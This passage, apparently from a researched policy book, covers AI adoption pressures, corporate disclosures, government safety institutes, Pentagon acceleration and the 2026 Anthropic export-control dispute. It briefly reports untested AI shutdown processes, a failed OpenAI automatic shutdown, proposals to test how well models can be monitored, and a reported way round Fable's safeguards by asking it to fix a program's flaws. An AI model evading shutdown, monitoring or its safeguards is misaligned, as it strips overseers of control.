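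Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Lawyers lean towards Altman's view. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves the companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted clearer guidance from regulators. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already revising their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

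Laboratories can much more easily defend sharing safety test results, or agreeing on how to run the tests, than agreeing not to train a larger model before a certain date. But the agreement to delay is the one that would relieve their fear of falling behind, so the cooperation the law most readily allows does not reduce the pressure to race.

Politicians mostly distrusted the request. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and protection from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by the leading firms to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption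 Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the four leading companies could preserve their lead, and a government that granted it would have to trust what they said about the danger. But President Trump had also said that strong regulation would drive the same companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he could not see why they would ask for it. People who warn against their own product despite that risk may simply believe the warning.

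By the start of December 2026 OpenAI had published a more definite plan. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an account on ai-today.org, explains that developers would agree on a series of thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI offered to measure progress using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and published its own scores over time. The company repeated that a laboratory which holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said that its own pauses had caused it to lose ground. It did not say where the thresholds should lie or how a developer would pass one.

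## Companies buying generative AI, 2023 to 2026

A bank or a drinks maker that buys a chatbot, or software with a language model inside it, hopes to save time or win customers. Its managers may also worry that a competitor will adopt AI first. There is more evidence about these companies' motives than about those of hospitals or car makers, because consultancies and software companies have surveyed managers repeatedly since ChatGPT appeared, and listed companies discuss AI in public documents. Much of this evidence comes from firms that sell AI or advice about it.

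### What executives report about falling behind

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025. According to IBM (2025), 64% said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. The ferry company's board was in the same position. But only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" when adopting technology.

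The 64% figure shows that most chief executives recognise the fear, but not how many AI purchases it causes. IBM's statement was about "some technologies" in general, so a chief executive who had approved one doubtful software purchase could agree with it.

IBM sells AI software and consulting, as it once sold Watson for Oncology. In the foreword to the full version of the IBM Institute for Business Value's *5 mindshifts to supercharge business growth* (2025), IBM's vice chairman Gary Cohn wrote that leaders who do not use AI are "making a conscious business decision not to compete". In a later chapter, titled "Ignore the FOMO, lean into ROI", IBM advised its clients to look at return on investment and ignore the fear of missing out that the foreword had encouraged.

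ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026) reports a 2026 survey by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software. In it, 57% of organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia said they had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had, not because they had a strategy for it. If the answers are accurate, this is imitation under uncertainty. But ITPro does not give the number of organisations surveyed, and the result depends heavily on the wording. In the same survey, only 23% feared that their organisation would be left behind if it did not learn to understand AI better, and 28% feared choosing the wrong product.

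Executives also fear for their own jobs. *AI-driven job insecurity hits the C-suite amid scaling concerns* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll by the consultancy ADAPTOVATE of 300 senior executives at large American and Canadian firms. About 61% worried that failing to build AI into the business within two years could be fatal to the company, and 83% believed their ability to spread AI through the company already affected their performance reviews and job security. Asked why progress was slow, 82% blamed internal gatekeepers, including the people who control how the company oversees its models.

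ADAPTOVATE is paid to help companies reorganise, so it has an interest in finding obstacles. Some of those gatekeepers may well be slow for no good reason, but an executive whose job depends on spreading AI has a personal incentive to see a model reviewer as an obstacle.

### Calls to investors and annual reports

In 2025 the Financial Times compared what S&P 500 companies said about AI on earnings calls, where executives present results and answer analysts' questions, with what they wrote in their annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The journalists used AI tools to find and classify each mention of AI, and then checked the results.

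The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI*, a reprint of the analysis, reports that 374 of the 500 companies had mentioned AI on earnings calls over twelve months, and that they discussed it in wholly positive terms on 87% of the calls. Few could explain what they had gained, and most of the benefits they expected were vague, such as higher productivity. Coca-Cola's executives sounded excited about AI, but the company mainly used it to make a television commercial. Companies that supply data centres, such as the equipment maker Caterpillar, gave much clearer accounts of their gains, but they profit from other companies' spending on AI whether or not those companies benefit.

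Companies expressed far more worry in their annual reports. More than half of the S&P 500 listed cybersecurity as an AI risk in 2024, and the next most common concern was that their own AI projects would fail. The newspaper concluded that, beyond the fear of missing out, few companies seemed able to describe how AI was improving their business. Haritha Khandabattu, an analyst at Gartner, told the paper that some leaders ask themselves, "What if my competitor solves it first?"

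Securities law explains part of the contrast. An annual report must list the most significant risks to the company, and shareholders can sue if one is left out, but no rule requires a similar list of benefits. The SEC has also fined companies for "AI-washing", or exaggerating what their AI does, which gives lawyers a reason to delete hopeful sentences. A company that had gained a great deal from AI could therefore still file a gloomy report. This explanation applies less well to the calls, where executives were free to describe definite gains and had good reason to, though some may have kept quiet to avoid helping competitors.

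### Why following a fashion pays

A technology can benefit the executives who adopt it before it benefits their company. Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, studied 100 of the largest American industrial companies in the early 1990s, when total quality management, self-managed teams and employee empowerment were in fashion. They counted press articles that linked each company with these techniques, adjusting for company size. They also used an earlier study's interviews with managers to identify which companies had seriously introduced total quality management, and 36 had.

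Staw and Epstein then examined profits, chief executives' pay, and reputation in Fortune magazine's annual survey of executives and financial analysts. Over three to five years, the techniques had no detectable effect on profitability. But between 1991 and 1995, companies that had introduced total quality management gained about a third of a point in reputation compared with similar companies that had not. The gain was moderate, since the average score was 6.7 and scores typically varied by about 0.9.

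Press coverage linking a company with the techniques raised its reputation further, even after Staw and Epstein allowed for whether the company had actually introduced total quality management. Chief executives of companies with more of this coverage also received higher salaries and bonuses, but not more long-term pay, such as stock options.

*The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) summarises Ping Wang's study of 109 large American companies between 1994 and 2003. The study covered eight technologies that had been fashionable, including e-commerce and software for managing customer relationships. When press articles linking a company with a fashionable technology increased by 1%, the company's reputation score rose by 0.52% the following year, and its chief executive's salary and bonus rose by 0.27%. The company's reputation rose even if it had not bought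 the technology.

Companies that did invest gained too. Each additional $1 million was associated with about $45,000 more in pay for the chief executive the next year, regardless of company performance, and with 0.66 points more on a ten-point reputation scale. The reputation figure cannot hold for large sums, because $10 million would then add more than six points. Companies that invested more than their peers did worse on profits in the following year but better by the third.

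Wang's result partly supports following fashion. Companies often dropped the management techniques once enthusiasm faded, but most of the information technologies became a normal part of work and eventually benefited the companies that adopted them. He also found that a company gained no reputation from adopting a technology after its press coverage had peaked. A chief executive who waits for evidence may therefore buy a better product but receive less praise and no bonus for it.

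Neither study was an experiment, and journalists may write more about companies that are already improving in other ways. Both studies reduced this problem by using earlier coverage to predict later reputation. They cover large American companies before generative AI existed, and neither measured harm. If the pattern still holds, executives can gain from announcing an AI project whether or not anyone has tested it.

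### What companies disclose about risk

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 12% of S&P 500 companies reported AI as a material risk in 2023, and 72% did in 2025. The number rose from 14 to 63 among financial companies and from 5 to 47 among health care companies. The most common concern, reported by 38% of companies, was damage to reputation, for example from a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers or a project that fails to deliver what the company promised.

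Such counts depend on how researchers classify the sentences. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 20% of S&P 500 companies cited AI-related cybersecurity risk in 2024. The Financial Times, looking at the same index and the same kind of document, put the share at more than half. The steep rise is probably real, since a separate study of many more companies also found one, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

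*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. More than a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the section describing their business. The average company devoted fewer than three sentences to AI risk.

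The researchers also closely read 444 sentences from 50 companies. The companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most often. Competitive risks included losing customers to rivals with better AI and failing to adopt AI fast enough, so some companies that appear worried about AI's dangers are reporting a fear of falling behind. Companies also mentioned cyberattacks, privacy, bias and unreliable systems. None of the 50 mentioned workers losing jobs to AI, environmental harm or dangerous abilities in the models.

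Most of the wording was general enough to fit any company. The largest technology companies tended to blame other people for misusing AI and seldom acknowledged that their own systems might be at fault. One exception was an infrastructure fund run by Blackstone, the investment firm, which admitted that neither it nor the companies it owned could fully check how an AI system reached its results. The sample was small, and the researchers did not formally measure how standardised the language was.

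A company can disclose a risk without investigating it, since a lawyer can draft the disclosure in an afternoon by adapting a competitor's. The ferry company could tell its shareholders that automatic docking might cause accidents and still cancel the captain's winter trial. The law also requires companies to disclose only dangers to themselves and their investors. If a faulty program unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants, the company has to mention the rejections in its annual report only if they might cost it money.

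Disclosure can still lead to scrutiny. In cybersecurity, companies wrote more about their risks after the SEC issued guidance, although researchers disagree about whether the disclosures became more informative. In 2023 the SEC required companies to describe how they manage cybersecurity risk. Far fewer companies disclose who is responsible for overseeing AI than disclose its risks. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a finding that 22% of S&P 500 companies, and 6% of companies in the broader Russell 3000 index, disclosed that their boards oversee AI.

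### Whether anyone has tested the off switch

A tested control is better evidence of scrutiny than a paragraph in a report. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 specialists in 2026. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system and tested it regularly (ISACA, 2026), while 39% did not know whether a documented process existed (KBI.Media, *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*, 2026). That leaves about half whose organisations had no documented process or did not test it regularly.

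The poll also found that 56% of respondents did not know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 36% said that people approve most of an AI system's actions before it carries them out, and 20% did not know who would be responsible if a system caused serious harm. The share of organisations with a formal AI policy did rise, from 28% to 38% in a year.

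ISACA sells courses and credentials in auditing and securing AI, so it benefits when organisations think they lack those skills. The people it polled may also not know about a shutdown process that exists. But they work in audit, security and privacy, and are among those a company would call when a system went wrong, so it matters if they do not know how to stop it. Testing a shutdown process matters as well as documenting it, since OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September 2026 and it failed when needed.

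Most hospitals with predictive models say they have tested them on their own patients. Hospitals therefore seem to do better, but the figures are not directly comparable, because checking a model's accuracy is different from practising how to turn it off.

The surveys of motives and the poll about controls had different respondents, so they cannot show whether the companies that bought AI out of fear are the ones with untested controls. Companies may neglect shutdown tests for more ordinary reasons, such as believing that a program for drafting emails does not need them.

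### Two failures

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited academic works that did not exist. The department had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that helps it penalise welfare recipients who do not meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the invented references, one of which credited a colleague of his with a book she had not written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

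A corrected version, published in October, disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool built on an OpenAI model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the corrections did not change the report's recommendations.

Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have found the errors by looking up the references, but the public learned of them because an outsider happened to know the field. There is no evidence that staff used the tool out of fear of falling behind, so the case is more informative about checking than about motives. The errors were also unusually easy to prove. A reader can confirm in minutes that a book does not exist, whereas an expert would need days to find a weak argument written by the same tool.

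According to Lichtenberg's article, Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems that it meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems did not perform as Ford had hoped. Its vice president for vehicle hardware engineering said the company had mistakenly thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" would give it a high-quality product.

Ford then rehired veteran engineers, who trained the automated systems and younger colleagues. It has since returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. Ford corrected the mistake partly because defects in cars are visible and outsiders measure them. Companies that use AI to write reports or sort job applications seldom have an outside measure of quality.

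### The case that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that companies are rushing to adopt AI. They distinguish inventing a model from building useful products and from the spread of those products through the economy. New models may appear every few months, they argue, but people, organisations and laws change over years or decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it.

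Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes can hurt people. Companies in those fields face regulators, lawsuits and the loss of customers, and they need to understand how a system fails before they rely on it. Many programs that help make serious decisions, such as assessing defendants in criminal cases, use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The two cite Epic's sepsis alarm as a model that looked accurate in development but performed worse than expected in hospitals. If they are right, fear of falling behind mostly leads companies to adopt chatbots for tasks like drafting emails, where mistakes do little harm, and safety concerns slow the more dangerous uses without anyone having to call for restraint.

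American census data support the claim that adoption is slow. The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% had, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) estimates that the share around the end of 2025 was 18% unweighted and 32% weighted. In census data up to August 2026, shown in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, use ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

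Other surveys produce much higher figures. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organisations used AI regularly in at least one function. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey said they used generative AI for work in November 2025. These results need not conflict with the census, which counts a three-person bakery and a national bank as one firm each. Employees can use a chatbot without their employer having adopted it, and McKinsey's figure includes organisations where only one department uses AI. But an executive who reads that 88% of organisations use AI may conclude that their company is among the last to adopt it, when most American firms do not use it at all.

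Firms' plans have also been modest and fairly accurate. Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned in early 2025 to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many were. More than 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, slightly above the 17% to 20% that the Census Bureau recorded up to early May. The figures cannot be compared over a longer period because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use in producing goods or services and began asking about its use in any business function.

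The low census figures weaken the case that companies in general are rushing to adopt AI, but they do not show that companies are careful with dangerous uses, because they record only whether a firm uses AI, not what it uses it for. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on regulators, courts and buyers noticing which uses are dangerous, but they did not notice the danger of the sepsis alarm for years.

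### The cost of waiting

Ryan McManus, who advises company boards on AI and heads the New York chapter of an association of company directors, thinks most companies are adopting AI too slowly. In September 2026, days after the heads of several laboratories had backed a slowdown in AI development, he wrote that companies outside the laboratories should speed up. He blamed a shortage of skilled people and managers who delay to protect themselves, and warned that competitors would not wait. His argument appeals to the fear of falling behind, and he sells help with AI, but neither makes his advice wrong.

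Studies show that generative AI can make workers more productive. In a 2023 study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster, and graders rated their work higher. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support staff at a software company resolved about 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and that less experienced workers gained most. A company that spends three years deciding whether to allow such tools loses those gains, and so do its customers. In some fields, delay may also hurt people, as the low injury rate of Waymo's cars suggests.

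Adopting AI quickly is reasonable when a person checks the result and a mistake would do little harm, but it is a poor policy for a system that penalises welfare recipients. A company can be both too slow and careless. It may spend a year debating whether staff can use a chatbot while one of its departments connects an AI agent to the customer database without a tested way to stop it.

### What companies have gained so far

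Most companies have yet to see the returns they expected. In IBM's 2025 survey, chief executives said only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. Of the specialists in ISACA's 2026 poll, 22% said returns had met or exceeded expectations, 20% reported limited returns, and most of the others thought it was too early to tell or did not know. Orgvue found that 78% of organisations had AI projects that failed or never got past the pilot stage. According to Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, fewer than 40% of the companies in McKinsey's survey reported measurable gains.

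The Financial Times also quoted a finding from the MIT Media Lab that 95% of generative AI pilots in the workplace had failed. The figure is less reliable than its fame suggests, because the researchers counted pilots as failures if they had no measurable effect on profits, a severe test for projects a few months old, and relied on a fairly small number of interviews and questionnaires.

*Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, provides better evidence. They had no product to sell and surveyed almost 6,000 executives from representative samples of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of the firms reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity in the previous three years, but the firms expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The executives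 answered before the more capable agents of 2026 appeared, so the results may already understate what companies can do with AI.

Generative AI can produce large gains in experiments and small gains in companies, because a worker who writes a memo 40% faster saves the company money only if the time saved goes to something useful. Electricity and the technologies in Wang's study paid off after companies had changed how they worked, which suggests that the returns on AI may also come later.

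In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives IBM surveyed expected AI to mainly drive growth by 2026. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), a survey of 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026, 10% said that it did. The comparison is imperfect because IBM asked about generative AI in 2024 and about AI agents in 2026. Nearly three quarters of the chief executives now expect AI to mainly drive growth by 2030. They revised the promise, as in van Lente's cycle, by setting a later date and a higher target.

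The 2026 report also states that companies with "AI-first" chief executives had 17% higher revenue growth than others over three years. IBM, which sells quantum computers, defined this group by their agreement with five statements, including that their company had a team studying how quantum computing would affect its industry. Companies that are already growing can more easily afford such a team, so the result does not show that AI caused the growth.

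Disappointing returns may be weakening companies' fear of falling behind on AI. Rice (2026), a Gartner analyst, wrote in *Analyst Take* in March 2026 that company technology chiefs were suffering from "FOMO-fatigue". Fear that competitors would race ahead no longer led them to approve new AI ideas, and they wanted their current projects to deliver first. This is Rice's impression from talking to clients, not a survey finding, and Gartner sells advice on that problem. Orgvue's figures seem to point the other way, since 83% of organisations planned to spend more on AI in 2026. Both can be true if companies are putting more money into fewer projects.

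Rice describes scrutiny of value for money, like the scrutiny that ended the expert systems boom in the 1980s. A project may pass even if nobody knows how to shut it down.

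## Governments from the Bletchley summit to 2026

Governments can require companies to run safety tests that would otherwise be voluntary, such as testing an off switch. But they also want the growth and military strength they expect from AI, and they buy the technology themselves. Since 2023 their interest in AI safety has risen, narrowed and risen again, for different reasons each time.

### 2023: a warning, a summit and the first institutes

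On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was easy to sign because it contained no specific demands.

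A week later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first international summit on AI safety. He told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to become the geographical home of AI safety regulation. Politicians can fear falling behind in regulating a technology as well as in developing it, and Sunak saw a role that no other country had yet taken.

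In April 2023, before the warning, the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt large AI models of its own. Over the summer, ministers and the taskforce's new chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, turned it towards testing models for dangers. The warnings seem to have led the government to scrutinise AI with money it had set aside because of high expectations for the technology.

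The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and several leading laboratories agreed to let governments test their models before release.

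In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI two days before the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute while she was in London for it. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covers discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Its firmest rule, based on the Defense Production Act of 1950, required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The rule did not give officials the power to stop a release.

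Neither institute could require laboratories to provide access to their models. The British one inherited the taskforce's £100 million, while Congress gave the American one $10 million for 2024. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading laboratories had still not given the British institute access to models before release. Access improved later that year. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute test models before release since 2024.

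Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada set up similar institutes within about a year, before anyone could show that such bodies made AI safer. Governments copied one another's safety testing while unsure whether it worked, and the same kind of imitation probably helped persuade hospitals to buy surgical robots.

### 2025: security, growth and a race

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after he returned to office. The same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones and, by the company's account, cost far less to train. A week later, the American chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. American politicians who feared falling behind could now point to DeepSeek as a specific rival with a working product.

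France hosted the next major summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security.

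Three days after the summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name would reflect the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would help Britain "to unleash AI and grow the economy". The government expected a stronger institute to raise public confidence and so increase the use of AI. Kyle insisted that the work would not change, but the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Fortune (2025) compared his words with the calls that week for governments to be less averse to risk.

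Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start is only partly right. In 2023, the government described the institute's purpose as covering risks from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes experts who objected, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how technology affects society. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticised the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, arguing that the most advanced models are a security risk because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

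Scrutiny of the gravest dangers continued after the institute changed its name. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that threats might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that his department was handling bias through other programmes. The institute's budget, which it puts at about £66 million a year, gives no sign of a retreat either. But the announcement of the new name also included an agreement with Anthropic to find uses for its AI in public services. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but the government was now courting a company whose models it tested, as Arizona had courted Uber.

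In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CIO Dive quotes Lutnick's complaint that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), and look for foreign influence in rivals' AI.

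Officials who study only "demonstrable" risks will be late to study new ones. Still, the centre stayed in the same agency, as NIST (2025) told its advisers, and remained the industry's main contact for testing. It kept examining models with their developers' consent.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and compares this with the space race. It says the winner will be whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem", and will set the world's standards. Unlike the race to the Moon, this one cannot be won for good. Another country can always overtake the leader, so an official who accepts the comparison never reaches a point at which it is safe to slow down.

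DARPA's officials had used Japan in much the same way in 1983 to win money for Strategic Computing, though some of them doubted the threat. The evidence of competition was stronger in 2025 because DeepSeek's model existed and anyone could test it. Race language also did not rule out safety work. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the plan's priorities, which include evaluating models, researching how they work inside, and protecting against biological attack.

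The European Union had gone furthest in legislating. Its AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, puts strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants, and sets separate duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, and that it wanted to reduce the burden on business.

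The standards were late, but the Commission could have published interim guidance and kept the date. European leaders had been worrying openly since 2024 that their economy was falling behind America's and China's. The duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect on schedule in August 2025.

### The Pentagon as a buyer

Governments also adopt AI, and armed forces have the strongest reason to fear falling behind. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, issued a six-page AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

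Hegseth did not define alignment. Most readers took it to mean what AI researchers mean by it, though in an office memo it can also mean agreement between departments. He also gave no estimate of either risk. The comparison might be right for a tool that drafts supply orders, where a mistake does little harm and delay wastes time every day. It is much less clearly right for a program that helps choose targets. The strategy covers both, from office work to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

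The memo changed testing and oversight in several ways:

- Hegseth named "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where staff must remove obstacles, together with data sharing, contracting and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying.
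- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war", and the AI office must report how fast each leading project deploys its systems.
- Within 180 days, contracts for AI must allow "any lawful use", so a supplier cannot forbid particular military uses.

The second change could have the widest effect. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but this requirement comes from a departmental directive, not a statute. Hegseth did not say whether the board could waive it.

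The 30-day target would leave testers less time than some laboratories spend testing a model before releasing it. In May 2025 Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees operational testing of weapons from 94 people to 46, arguing that it duplicated other work. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own purchases.

The headline of Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) summed up the reaction of much of the trade press. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI surge is a reckless, unviable defense strategy* argued that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and criteria for sound experiments. But usage is easier to measure than impact, so it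 will probably dominate the monthly reports.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* raised the opposite worry, warning that the Pentagon was treating AI as a subject for research when the technology could already speed up contracts and predict which aircraft parts would fail. The worst outcome might be a shrinking workforce without useful software.

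Adoption sped up. Daily users of GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy repeated Hegseth's trade-off in its own strategy. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the managers who have to carry out the policy, the naval officer Courtney calls it an "unambiguous mandate" for adoption at wartime speed. None of these sources shows whether the software caused harm or whether anyone was recording it.

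The demand for "any lawful use" also led to a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, which wanted to keep some limits on the military use of its model Claude. The government responded by trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides went to court.

### 2026: a model that alarmed the Treasury

In April 2026, during that dispute, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the big Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", according to Just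 Security.

Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, with technology executives as guests, but cancelled the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, and said he did not want to endanger that lead. Twelve days later he signed a version that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical. But *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences, one of them in the government's early access to models. The fear of losing to China therefore delayed the order and changed its terms.

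The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs security agencies to build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer may also choose those partners with officials, so that banks or hospitals can repair their systems first. Every step is voluntary for developers, and one clause rules out reading the order as permission for compulsory licensing.

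The procedure covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or the possibility that a model escapes its makers' control. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of it being voluntary but feared that officials would have so much discretion that they could "weaponize" it against companies they were fighting, such as Anthropic.

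Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos or the related model Fable. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Export controls normally stop goods and technical data from leaving the country, but they also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

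Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials how to get round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws Fable found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Before release, its own staff, the American government, Britain's institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly.

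Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small. Its argument about consequences is harder to dismiss. Every safeguard in the industry has some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases. Anthropic also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

The government published little that would let outsiders judge its decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials were not seriously frightened and were punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that officials who had worried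 about Mythos for two months heard of a weakness and used the only legal tool they had.

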